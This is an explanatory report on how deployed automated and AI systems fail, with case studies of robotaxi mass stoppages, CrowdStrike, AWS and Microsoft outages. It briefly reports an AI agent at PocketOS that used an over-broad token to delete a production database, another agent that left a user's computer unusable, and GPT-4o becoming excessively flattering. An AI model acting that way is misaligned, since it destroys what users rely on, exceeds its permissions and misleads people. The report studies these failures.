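# How deployed AI and automated systems fail, from breakdown to damage faster than people can stop

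## What counts as a failure, and what kinds there are

An automated system carries out a task without a person performing each step. Some, such as the programs that place orders on a stock exchange, follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. Others use machine learning, where software learns its behaviour from examples. These include driverless taxis, which rely partly on machine learning, and the language models that now write code and operate other software for their users. All of these systems sometimes fail. They may stop, keep running but give wrong results, destroy something they should have left alone, or set off other systems until a small error becomes a large one. People can often limit the damage if they have time to notice the problem, work out what it is and act, but sometimes the damage is complete within seconds.

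Engineers who study dependable computing have a vocabulary for failures. Two professional bodies set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980. The best-known version of the vocabulary is in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which defines the main terms for anything from a single logic gate to a network with its human operators. Researchers still use it for much newer systems. For example, *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery in language-model agents, cites it.

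### From fault to harm

A *fault* is the cause of the trouble, such as a coding mistake, a wrong setting or a worn part. An *error*, in the technical sense, is a wrong state inside the system, such as a false number in memory, that may lead to a failure later. A *failure* is the event in which the system does not deliver what it should. Randell (2008), in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, described the three as a cause, a state and an event, and thought keeping them distinct mattered far more than agreeing on their names.

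*Harm* is a loss that a real person or organisation suffers. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a consequence of failure, which they use to grade the failure's severity, and don't include it as a link in the chain. This report makes it a separate link because many failures harm nobody.

This invented example shows all four. A pharmacy's program posts a patient thirty tablets, one for each day, and books the next parcel for thirty days later. The fault is that the programmer wrote it to count 28 days in every February, which can go unnoticed for years because it has no effect until a leap year. On 10 February 2028, the program adds thirty days and stores the next delivery date as 12 March instead of 11 March. This wrong date is the error, and it will not affect the patient if a pharmacist happens to rebook the order in time. Otherwise, no parcel comes on 11 March, which is the failure. A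 patient with a few spare tablets is unharmed, but a patient with epilepsy and no spare tablets misses a dose and has a seizure, which is the harm.

The chain can stop at any step. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of a system, because the program overwrites the wrong value, never uses it, or has a duplicate component that compensates for it. The chain can also continue into other systems. The late parcel is a failure of the pharmacy's program and an external fault for a care home that relies on the pharmacy. Randell writes the sequence without a beginning or an end: failure, fault, error, failure, fault, and so on.

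Anyone who compares accident reports should check how each one uses these words. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that their meanings vary across standards. It follows an international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. This reverses the first two links, so the programmer's slip about February would be the error and the faulty code would be the fault.

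### The kinds of failure

A system's output can be wrong in content, as when a bank balance is incorrect, in timing, as when a parcel arrives late, or in both. When both go wrong, the system either halts, so that users see no further activity, or behaves erratically, delivering the wrong output at the wrong time. The practical distinction is between stopping and acting wrongly, because a stopped system can hurt the people who depended on it, while one that acts wrongly can add new damage for as long as it runs.

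A failure is signalled if the system detects it and gives a warning. The detector can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. In this report, a *silent failure* is one where the system keeps running and gives no sign that its results are wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call that an unsignalled failure and use "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, so the term can mean nearly opposite things in two documents.

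Failures also differ in how they appear to users. A failure is consistent if every user gets the same incorrect service, and inconsistent if some users get wrong results while others may get correct ones. Complaints about an inconsistent failure are easy to mistake for isolated problems. Severity is measured separately, and ranges from failures whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service to catastrophic ones whose harm is orders of magnitude greater.

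| Example | Stops or acts wrongly | What is wrong | Signalled? | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis stall in traffic | Stops | Service ceases | Yes, to the passenger | Many cars at once |
| A fraud program flags an honest customer | Acts wrongly | Content | No | One customer, while others get correct decisions |
| An AI agent deletes a database | Acts wrongly | Content | No warning beforehand | Everyone who relies on the data |
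| A trading program sends orders nobody intended | Acts wrongly | Content and timing | Often not | The firm first, then the market |

Three of these rows are based on well-known cases. At least 100 driverless cars belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The database belonged to PocketOS, a small software company whose founder's account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The trading program belonged to the American firm Knight Capital.

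The same failure can be classified differently depending on who observes it. The Independent's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that one passenger's screen read "Driving system malfunction". The failure was therefore signalled to that passenger, but the driver coming up behind had no such message.

### Accidents and attacks

The definition of a failure does not depend on anyone's motive, but faults can be classified by motive. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious when someone introduces it to cause harm, and a malicious fault from outside the system is an attack. Here, "accident" broadly covers any failure without a malicious fault, including those that result from deliberate decisions made without ill will, such as leaving out a safeguard to save money or keep a system fast.

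In a particular case, it can be hard to separate an outside attack from an internal fault, because an attack usually needs a vulnerability, which is a fault already present in the system. Randell gives the example of a hacker who exploits a bug that a programmer left behind. Even without the hacker, an ordinary mistake could trigger the same bug.

This report covers accidents, and includes attacks only where the same weakness can lead to both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar division, treating malicious use and malfunctions as separate families of risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) examined 487 public records of agent-related events and counted 92 with no adversary, 87 of which had consequences for a real party. These records cover only events that became public, so they can't provide a failure rate. The paper also found that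 an attacker's instruction triggers all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a published test set for agents, so an agent could pass every test and still delete the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

### What an AI agent is, and what it needs in order to act

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using other software. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not choose among them. It sets four conditions for including a system in its index of 30 products. The system must work with little oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal through several steps, which in practice means using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things, which requires write access to a computer and a choice of tools. It must also handle vague instructions and unfamiliar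 tasks.

Mechanically, an agent is a loop. *Agentic Software* (2026) writes it as two operations that repeat:

a(t) ← M(s(t), memory)

s(t+1) ← exec(a(t))

M is the language model and s(t) is the state of the system at step t, which can include the results of earlier commands. The model uses that state and its stored memory to produce an action a(t), such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software around the model executes the action, the state changes, and the loop starts again.

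A language model on its own only produces text. The damage happens in the exec step, when a system acts on that text. How much damage is possible depends on the tools and credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) that somebody has connected to the model. This access is separate from the agent's capability. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model together with a control loop, an interface and a set of permissions, and notes that a weak model can have broad credentials.

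*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access among the causes of incidents and mentions an agent with remote access to its user's machine whose changes left the computer unusable. At PocketOS, an agent used a token that was nominally for one limited function but carried broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*.

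Agents also differ from chatbots in this respect. Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running bad code it has written. An agent can run the code itself, so its errors can cause harm without a person acting on them.

### When a program follows its instructions to a ruinous result

Suppose an office manager sets a clean-up program to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. The program deletes exactly those files, including the only copies of the firm's old contracts. If the code has no mistakes, as is the case here, did anything fail?

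The blog Entropic Thoughts argues, in what it admits is a controversial position, that software in this situation has not failed, because it did what it was designed to do. On this view, software is pure design and doesn't break the way hardware does. The view has some merit because it leads people to examine the design instead of looking for a broken part, but it would also remove some of the worst events from the list of failures.

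Avižienis and colleagues avoid that result by defining a failure as a departure from a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than from the written description of that function. Output that matches the description can still be unacceptable, in which case the fault is in the description. In the office example, the manager wanted to get rid of files the firm did not need, and "unopened for a year" described those files poorly.

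The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers this the usual case. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that among the hundreds she has seen in 40 years, none came from a wrong implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one expert's experience, and her claim depends heavily on the word "complete", because after an accident people can redescribe almost any coding mistake as something the requirements should have ruled out. Still, her experience makes it hard to dismiss the clean-up program as a purely philosophical puzzle.

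Her other example shows a third source of failure, a change in the system around the software. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to an explosion.

The chain separates a failure from its causes. The failure belongs to the program, the instruction and the deployment together, but the fault behind it can be in any of them, and often there are several faults. The manager's rule was one. If the program could also permanently erase files without asking anyone to confirm, that was a second, and probably the easier of the two to fix.

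Under this wide definition, somebody must decide what the system should have done. Randell calls this judge a "judgemental system", which can be an automatic failure detector or a court of enquiry, and he accepts that different judges may disagree. They may well disagree about Wuhan, where the police spoke of a system failure. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites, at second hand, an unnamed industry source who thought the cars had probably stopped as a built-in safety response to something unexpected. That is speculation, and by September Baidu had still published no cause. If the source is right, each car did what its designers intended, but the passengers were still stranded in fast traffic.

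Hindsight can also make a reasonable action look like a failure, as when a trading program makes a sensible bet and loses. A rough test is whether the people responsible would have refused the action if they had seen it beforehand. The office manager would have refused, while an investor who had accepted the risk would have let the bet go ahead. The test works badly when outsiders bear the loss, as in Leveson's example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product but pollutes its surroundings. In such cases, someone other than the owner has to judge whether the system failed.

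Questions about what counts as a failure come up often with AI agents, because the specification is often just a sentence or two of ordinary language. Ezell and colleagues contrast asking for "a concise summary" with asking for a three-sentence summary. Only the second request gives a clear standard for checking the result. An investigator often has to work out what the user meant before they can say whether the agent failed.

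### Why cases without AI belong in the evidence

Many of the best-investigated failures of automated systems involve software without machine learning. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses that collect enough detail to trace causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary and mostly public information, so they usually lack the details investigators would most want, such as the record of an agent's intermediate reasoning. In many AI cases, the evidence is a company's statement or a customer's post.

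Much of the older evidence applies directly to AI, because credentials, backups, confirmation steps and shared servers are ordinary software whether or not a language model is issuing the commands. The older vocabulary also applies. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the faults of real agent systems by type, symptom and root cause, and its researchers tested the scheme on 145 developers.

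The comparison is weakest on finding the fault. An investigator can open the pharmacy's program, find the line about February and work out every date it will get wrong, but nobody can work out a language model's behaviour from its code this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such models learn from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions; training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network, and the model's behaviour comes from those strengths. *Agentic Software* adds that in an agent, the logic of each decision arises only while the system runs.

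Even the developer may not know why a system failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

Ordinary software is not transparent either. Avižienis and colleagues say that most faults remaining in large programs appear only under rare combinations of conditions and are very hard to reproduce. Leveson cites an estimate that a single aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10^40 possible states, far more than anyone could test. But once engineers find such a fault, they can usually point to it, correct it and check the correction. When a language model fails, they may have only a hypothesis about the cause, and retraining the model can change behaviour that nobody was checking.

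## Systems that stop working, many copies at once

In a breakdown, a system stops working. When one machine breaks down, people can usually work around it. Drivers steer past a stalled taxi, and a shop whose till fails opens another. Working around the failure is much harder when hundreds or millions of machines break down together, because there aren't enough spare machines or repair crews to cover for them all.

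In a *common-cause failure*, many copies of a system fail together because they share one fault or one dependency. They may share a line of code, a server, a power supply or a small team of people who answer requests for help.

### Why identical copies are not independent

Take a fleet of 100 driverless cars, each of which breaks down on one day in a thousand. If the breakdowns have nothing to do with one another, the chance that all 100 cars stop on a given day is

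(1/1000)^100 = 10^−300

which for practical purposes means never. Even a day with three or more stopped cars would come only about once in 18 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each car's breakdowns come from a server that the whole fleet uses. The server fails on one day in 10,000, and every car stops when it does. Reliability engineers often call the shared fraction beta (β). In the simplest model, they multiply it by q, the failure rate of a single copy:

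P(all stop) ≈ β × q = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per day

That is about once every 27 years, so a company with thirty such fleets, each on its own server, should expect to lose a whole fleet roughly once a year.

On average, one car breaks down every ten days with or without the shared server, so an operator who counts only breakdowns per car learns nothing about beta. A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a day when every car stops.

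Beta tends to be high for software because copies of a program are identical and often receive updates at the same moment, whereas two pumps from the same factory wear out at different times. AI services can be even more concentrated. If thousands of companies build agents on a language model that one provider runs, all those agents stop when the provider's service goes down.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

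Zhang (2026) reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that the police hotline began receiving calls about stopped cars at around 8:57 p.m. The 100 or more cars that stopped belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Sing Tao Headline, a Hong Kong outlet, put the service's Wuhan fleet at about 400. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the rest of the fleet was off duty or kept driving.

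One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his car stopped in its lane. He said trucks sped past on both sides and the SOS button was no use, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The phone on the rear-seat screen cut off each of his calls. About half an hour later, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu was still afraid to get out, and stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

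Another passenger, a Ms Zhou, told a similar story, except that her car warned her before it stopped. HK01 reported that it kept telling her there was a problem and not to open the door, drove on for more than ten minutes, and then stopped on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her leave, and the company charged her the full fare. If her account is right, something had detected a problem well before the car stopped, and the car may have had time to get off the elevated road first.

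Police said all the passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Two days after the stoppage, the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. But FintecDaily reported that five months later, Baidu had still not explained what the police had called a "system failure" or said what it had changed.

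The unofficial explanations disagree. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a simultaneous stop pointed to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's servers more than to the driving software. An article on the Chinese portal ifeng states this as fact but gives no source. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, crediting Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reported a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop to collect data. The recorded message about a network issue fits the first explanation, but it is weak evidence because companies use such messages for all sorts of trouble.

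Either explanation would make this a common-cause failure, but each would need a different fix. If the cars lost contact with a server, they need to be able to operate without it. If engineers sent the order, Baidu needs to limit who can send one and how many cars it can reach.

The authorities acted before any cause was public. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that they had stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, which also affected Baidu's competitors. In June, officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard. According to ifeng, it requires a car to use its own onboard systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August.

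### San Francisco, December 2025 and July 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published much more about a mass stoppage of its own. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and was changing the checks to suit a larger fleet.

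In a later filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their normal volume, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

A queue can run well for five hours and then suddenly back up when it becomes overloaded. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In an invented example, 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes thirty seconds to answer, so seven assistants can keep up. If each car instead sends a request every five minutes, the work needs 80 assistants. With only 70, the queue grows while the cars in it stand at junctions.

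Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo, which had first tried to keep the count confidential, pointed out that it includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, which is a fair objection to using it to measure the cars' effect on the city. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, misreported the count as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were there.

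The SFCTA's other figures are a better measure of the harm. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

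Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called this an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. In this report's terms, the fault was a rule made for a small fleet that Waymo kept after the fleet grew, and the cars all depended on the same group of people.

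Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Both changes make sense for power cuts, but the next mass stoppage had a different trigger.

*Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that robotaxis held up some of the traffic behind them for over three hours as the crowd went home. Estimates of how many cars got stuck range from around a dozen, in SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), to more than 30 in a single parking area, in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Some cars sat in traffic for so long that their batteries died,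 and they had to be towed.

Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. In *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help, and that even with one, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

The cars also blocked one another. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos that waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. The human drivers further back slowly realised that the line was not moving and overtook it car by car. Human drivers get stuck behind obstacles too, but they don't all make the same mistake for the same length of time. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had described robotaxis blocking one another after the December power cut. It warned that such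 a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

The evidence for July is thinner than for December. It comes mostly from videos, witnesses and short company statements. SlashGear noted a few days after the event that Waymo had not discussed it on its own public channels.

### Is a "safe stop" safe?

Koopman told Fortune that driverless cars, such as robotaxis, are generally programmed to stop and request remote assistance when their software can't determine what to do. They are designed this way because a faulty car can kill someone if it keeps moving, but mostly causes delay if it stops.

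This works well for one car on a quiet street with help nearby. On an elevated ring road, a stationary car is an obstacle in fast traffic, and its passengers must either stay inside or walk across live lanes. Zhu argued that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over. Lu's car eventually did. This suggests that it could still detect its surroundings and steer, at least by then, and that it could have spared him most of those two hours in a traffic lane.

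A car that carries on when it should have stopped may do more damage than one that stops. At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks on 4 July. One had passengers inside, and the other, which was empty, caught fire. At a dark junction, waiting unnecessarily usually causes a delay of a few minutes, but going at the wrong time can cause a collision with crossing traffic. The injury reports also give some support to stopping. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and ABC7 reported none from the fireworks or the gridlock. But these reports don't cover the delayed ambulance in December, and the people in the cars hit from behind in Wuhan may have been lucky.

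Whether the car should leave its lane depends on what has failed. Even moving to the shoulder is dangerous if its cameras have failed, but if it has only lost contact with a server, its cameras still work and it can probably leave the lane by itself. The draft Chinese standard seems reasonable for a lost connection, regardless of what happened in Wuhan.

Pulling over would still not solve the problem of many cars stopping at once. Industry analysts cited by TechNode suggested that the safe-stop mechanism in Wuhan may not have accounted for how large-scale failures affect traffic. A company learns very little about what happens when 100 cars stop at once by repeatedly testing one car, even if that car stops safely every time.

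### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A far larger common-cause failure came from a miscount of 21 inputs in Falcon, software from the American company CrowdStrike that watches computers for signs of attack. The failure began with a file of ordinary matching rules, of the kind CrowdStrike often sends out so that Falcon can recognise new attacks. Falcon also includes machine-learning models, but they did not cause the failure.

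CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 inputs. This made no difference for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

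On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and reached an invalid memory address. It was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's automated tests of the new type of rule used twelve fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and the new type passed. It also passed a stress test, because the rule used in that test was designed to match any possible value. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules before release, but it was built on the assumption that the software would receive all 21 inputs.

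If three independent checks each miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But CrowdStrike's checks had a common-cause failure of their own. They all missed the same kind of fault, so adding more checks like them would not have helped. Running the actual software once with a real pattern in the last field would have exposed the fault.

The CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*, and disrupted airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix most of those that had already crashed.

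Repair was slow because CrowdStrike's driver loads early when a computer starts, so that it can catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. An affected computer would restart, load the bad file and crash again, often before it could download the correction. Somebody had to start the machine in Windows' recovery mode and delete the file by hand, using commands like those the security firm Reveald (2024) published. Repairing 8.5 million computers at ten minutes each would take about 700 years of full-time work.

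By 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows machines online as before. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so more than 1% of those that did crash could still have been down.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the software check the length of a list before reading from it. It began testing every field with something other than a wildcard, and running every new rule through the software that would use it. It also introduced staged releases and let customers choose when and where to receive these updates. The company says this crash can't happen again, which is believable because it identified the fault so precisely. It still uses a kernel driver, saying that Windows does not yet support a robust security product without one. Another fault in that driver could crash a computer, though a staged release should reach far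 fewer computers before someone notices the problem.

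## Breakdowns that automatic recovery spreads

Every computer that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure had read the same bad file, and no crash caused another. In a *cascading failure*, each part that fails makes the next more likely to fail, usually because other parts have to take over its work. Large online services have software that sends this work to the parts still running. It acts within seconds, without a person's approval, and nearly always keeps the service up. In the outages described below, this kind of automatic recovery helped spread the damage. As far as their operators have described them, the systems that failed were ordinary automation without machine learning.

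### How an overload spreads

Suppose an email service has 100 servers, each able to handle one unit of work per second. Users send 72 units per second, which the service divides evenly among the running servers, so each of n running servers receives 72/n units per second.

| Servers running | Load on each | Time to answer, compared with an idle server |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 3.6 times as long |
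| 86 | 84% | 6 times |
| 80 | 90% | 10 times |
| 75 | 96% | 25 times |
| 70 | 103% | Grows without limit |

The last column comes from the simplest standard model of a queue, in which an average request takes 1/(1 − load) times as long as it would on an idle server. As load rises, delays grow slowly at first and then very fast. With 70 servers, work arrives faster than the servers can do it, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants.

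A hidden fault can leave a service with fewer spare servers than its operator thinks. Suppose 86 servers share a load that 72 could just about carry, so each runs at about 84% and the operator thinks 14 are spare. A fault makes a server freeze when its load goes above 88%, but nobody knows about it because it has no effect at 84%. The service can lose only four servers safely, which leaves the other 82 just under the limit. If a fifth drops out, the load on the remaining 81 rises to 89%. One of them freezes, its work moves to 80 servers that are already over the limit, and soon the whole service is down.

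Restarting the servers a few at a time doesn't help while users are still sending 72 units. If ten come back, each gets seven times what it can handle and freezes again. The operator has to restart at least 82 at once, or turn away about seven users in eight until more servers are ready.

### Why removing the trigger may not end the failure

In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem overloads a system, which stays overloaded after the problem ends. The most common reason is that programs resend requests that get no answer.

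Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can answer ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. Although this was only half the server's capacity, the server did not recover in the remaining thirty minutes of the simulation.

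The server's long queue kept the failure going. It held up to 150 requests, and when it was full, each request waited about 15 seconds. By then the client had given up and sent another, so the server was spending its time on answers nobody was waiting for. If every client uses all its retries, five requests a second become thirty, which is three times what the server can handle. The system recovered when the researchers cut the queue to 35 places, because a full queue then took only 3.5 seconds to clear and answers arrived before clients gave up.

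Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, see a general pattern in such cases. Each component responds to a shock in a way that would steady it if it were alone, but that unsettles another component. For example, a client sensibly retries and a server sensibly answers requests in the order they arrive, but together these rules can keep the server overloaded indefinitely. Operators usually respond by turning users away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think this doesn't address the real problem, and that a server can avoid lasting overload altogether by answering first-time requests before retries.

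Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the general account of these failures, also wanted engineers to focus on the loop. In a passage that Brooker (2021) quotes, they call the loop the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same stuck state.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studies 22 cases from 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports for the pattern. Retries sustained more than half of them. One case, at IBM, lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were of this kind. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to use their judgement where a report was vague, but they suggest that a rare type of failure accounts for a good share of the worst outages.

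Operators accept some of this risk because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. To prevent this, the operator would have to pay for a much larger database that is mostly idle.

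Isaacs and colleagues list an outage at OpenAI among recent metastable failures. An AI agent that repeats a failed request adds to the load like any other client. Isaacs and colleagues say that how to find vulnerable systems before they fail is an open problem.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS rents out computers and databases that many other companies use to run their services. One of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025. The best account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), is by AWS itself but includes unflattering details.

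Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into numerical addresses. Two automated processes keep its entries up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. The Enactor puts plans into effect, and AWS runs three independent copies of it so that one can fail without stopping updates. The failure went like this:

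1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
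4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. One of those old plans was now live. Deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. Each process had followed its rules, which were safe as long as no old plan was in use during the clean-up and updates were quick enough for the single check. This accident also required at least two Enactors, and AWS had more than one only for reliability.

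The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The outage lasted until the following afternoon because other systems had developed problems in the meantime.

One of these manages the physical servers behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. It holds a lease on each server, which it renews every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that leases timed out before it could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no prepared procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were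 back. This is a clear example of a metastable failure, because it continued for three hours after its trigger was gone.

The load balancers, which share traffic among machines, remove a machine from service if it fails a health check. New virtual machines were coming into service before their network settings had reached them, so working machines failed checks, then passed, then failed again. The extra activity slowed down the checking system, which triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic removal. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

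AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. That seems a good rule for health checks in general, because when half of all machines suddenly fail their checks, the fault may well be in the check.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 started with a software change the company had made in July. The change affected gateway servers, which pass connections between users and services such as Outlook and Teams. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* reports that the change was a fix for a previous issue. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) says the defect affected only the configuration used by Exchange Online, its email service.

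The defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks queue for one shared resource. Under certain loads, the queue used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

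Microsoft released the change gradually over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months. The staged release, a precaution CrowdStrike adopted after its own crash, did not catch the defect because the conditions that exposed it arose only long after the release was complete.

Those conditions occurred together on 12 November. At 1:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and software automatically moved Teams to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, and the final report to planned maintenance, during which Microsoft was installing a new version. Then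 North American traffic reached its daily peak, and the main outage began at 16:20 UTC.

From there, the failure resembled the one in the invented email service, although Microsoft has not said how close its servers were to their limit. As servers stopped responding, traffic management sent their users to other servers, which then hit the same defect. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary, as saying that this rerouting "is normally what makes the service resilient".

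The gateway is divided into thousands of separate units, which should have contained the damage but did not because of what Lamanna called "a separate issue". When North America ran out of capacity, traffic moved to other regions and spread the failure to them.

Engineers needed three hours to establish that the extra load came from missing servers rather than unusually heavy user traffic. The two causes look alike from a server that is still running. Engineers tried restarting servers, bypassing the faulty parts and shifting traffic, but servers that returned to service faced a backlog of waiting users and soon froze again. The backlog was only part of the reason they froze, because these servers, unlike AWS's management system, still contained the original defect.

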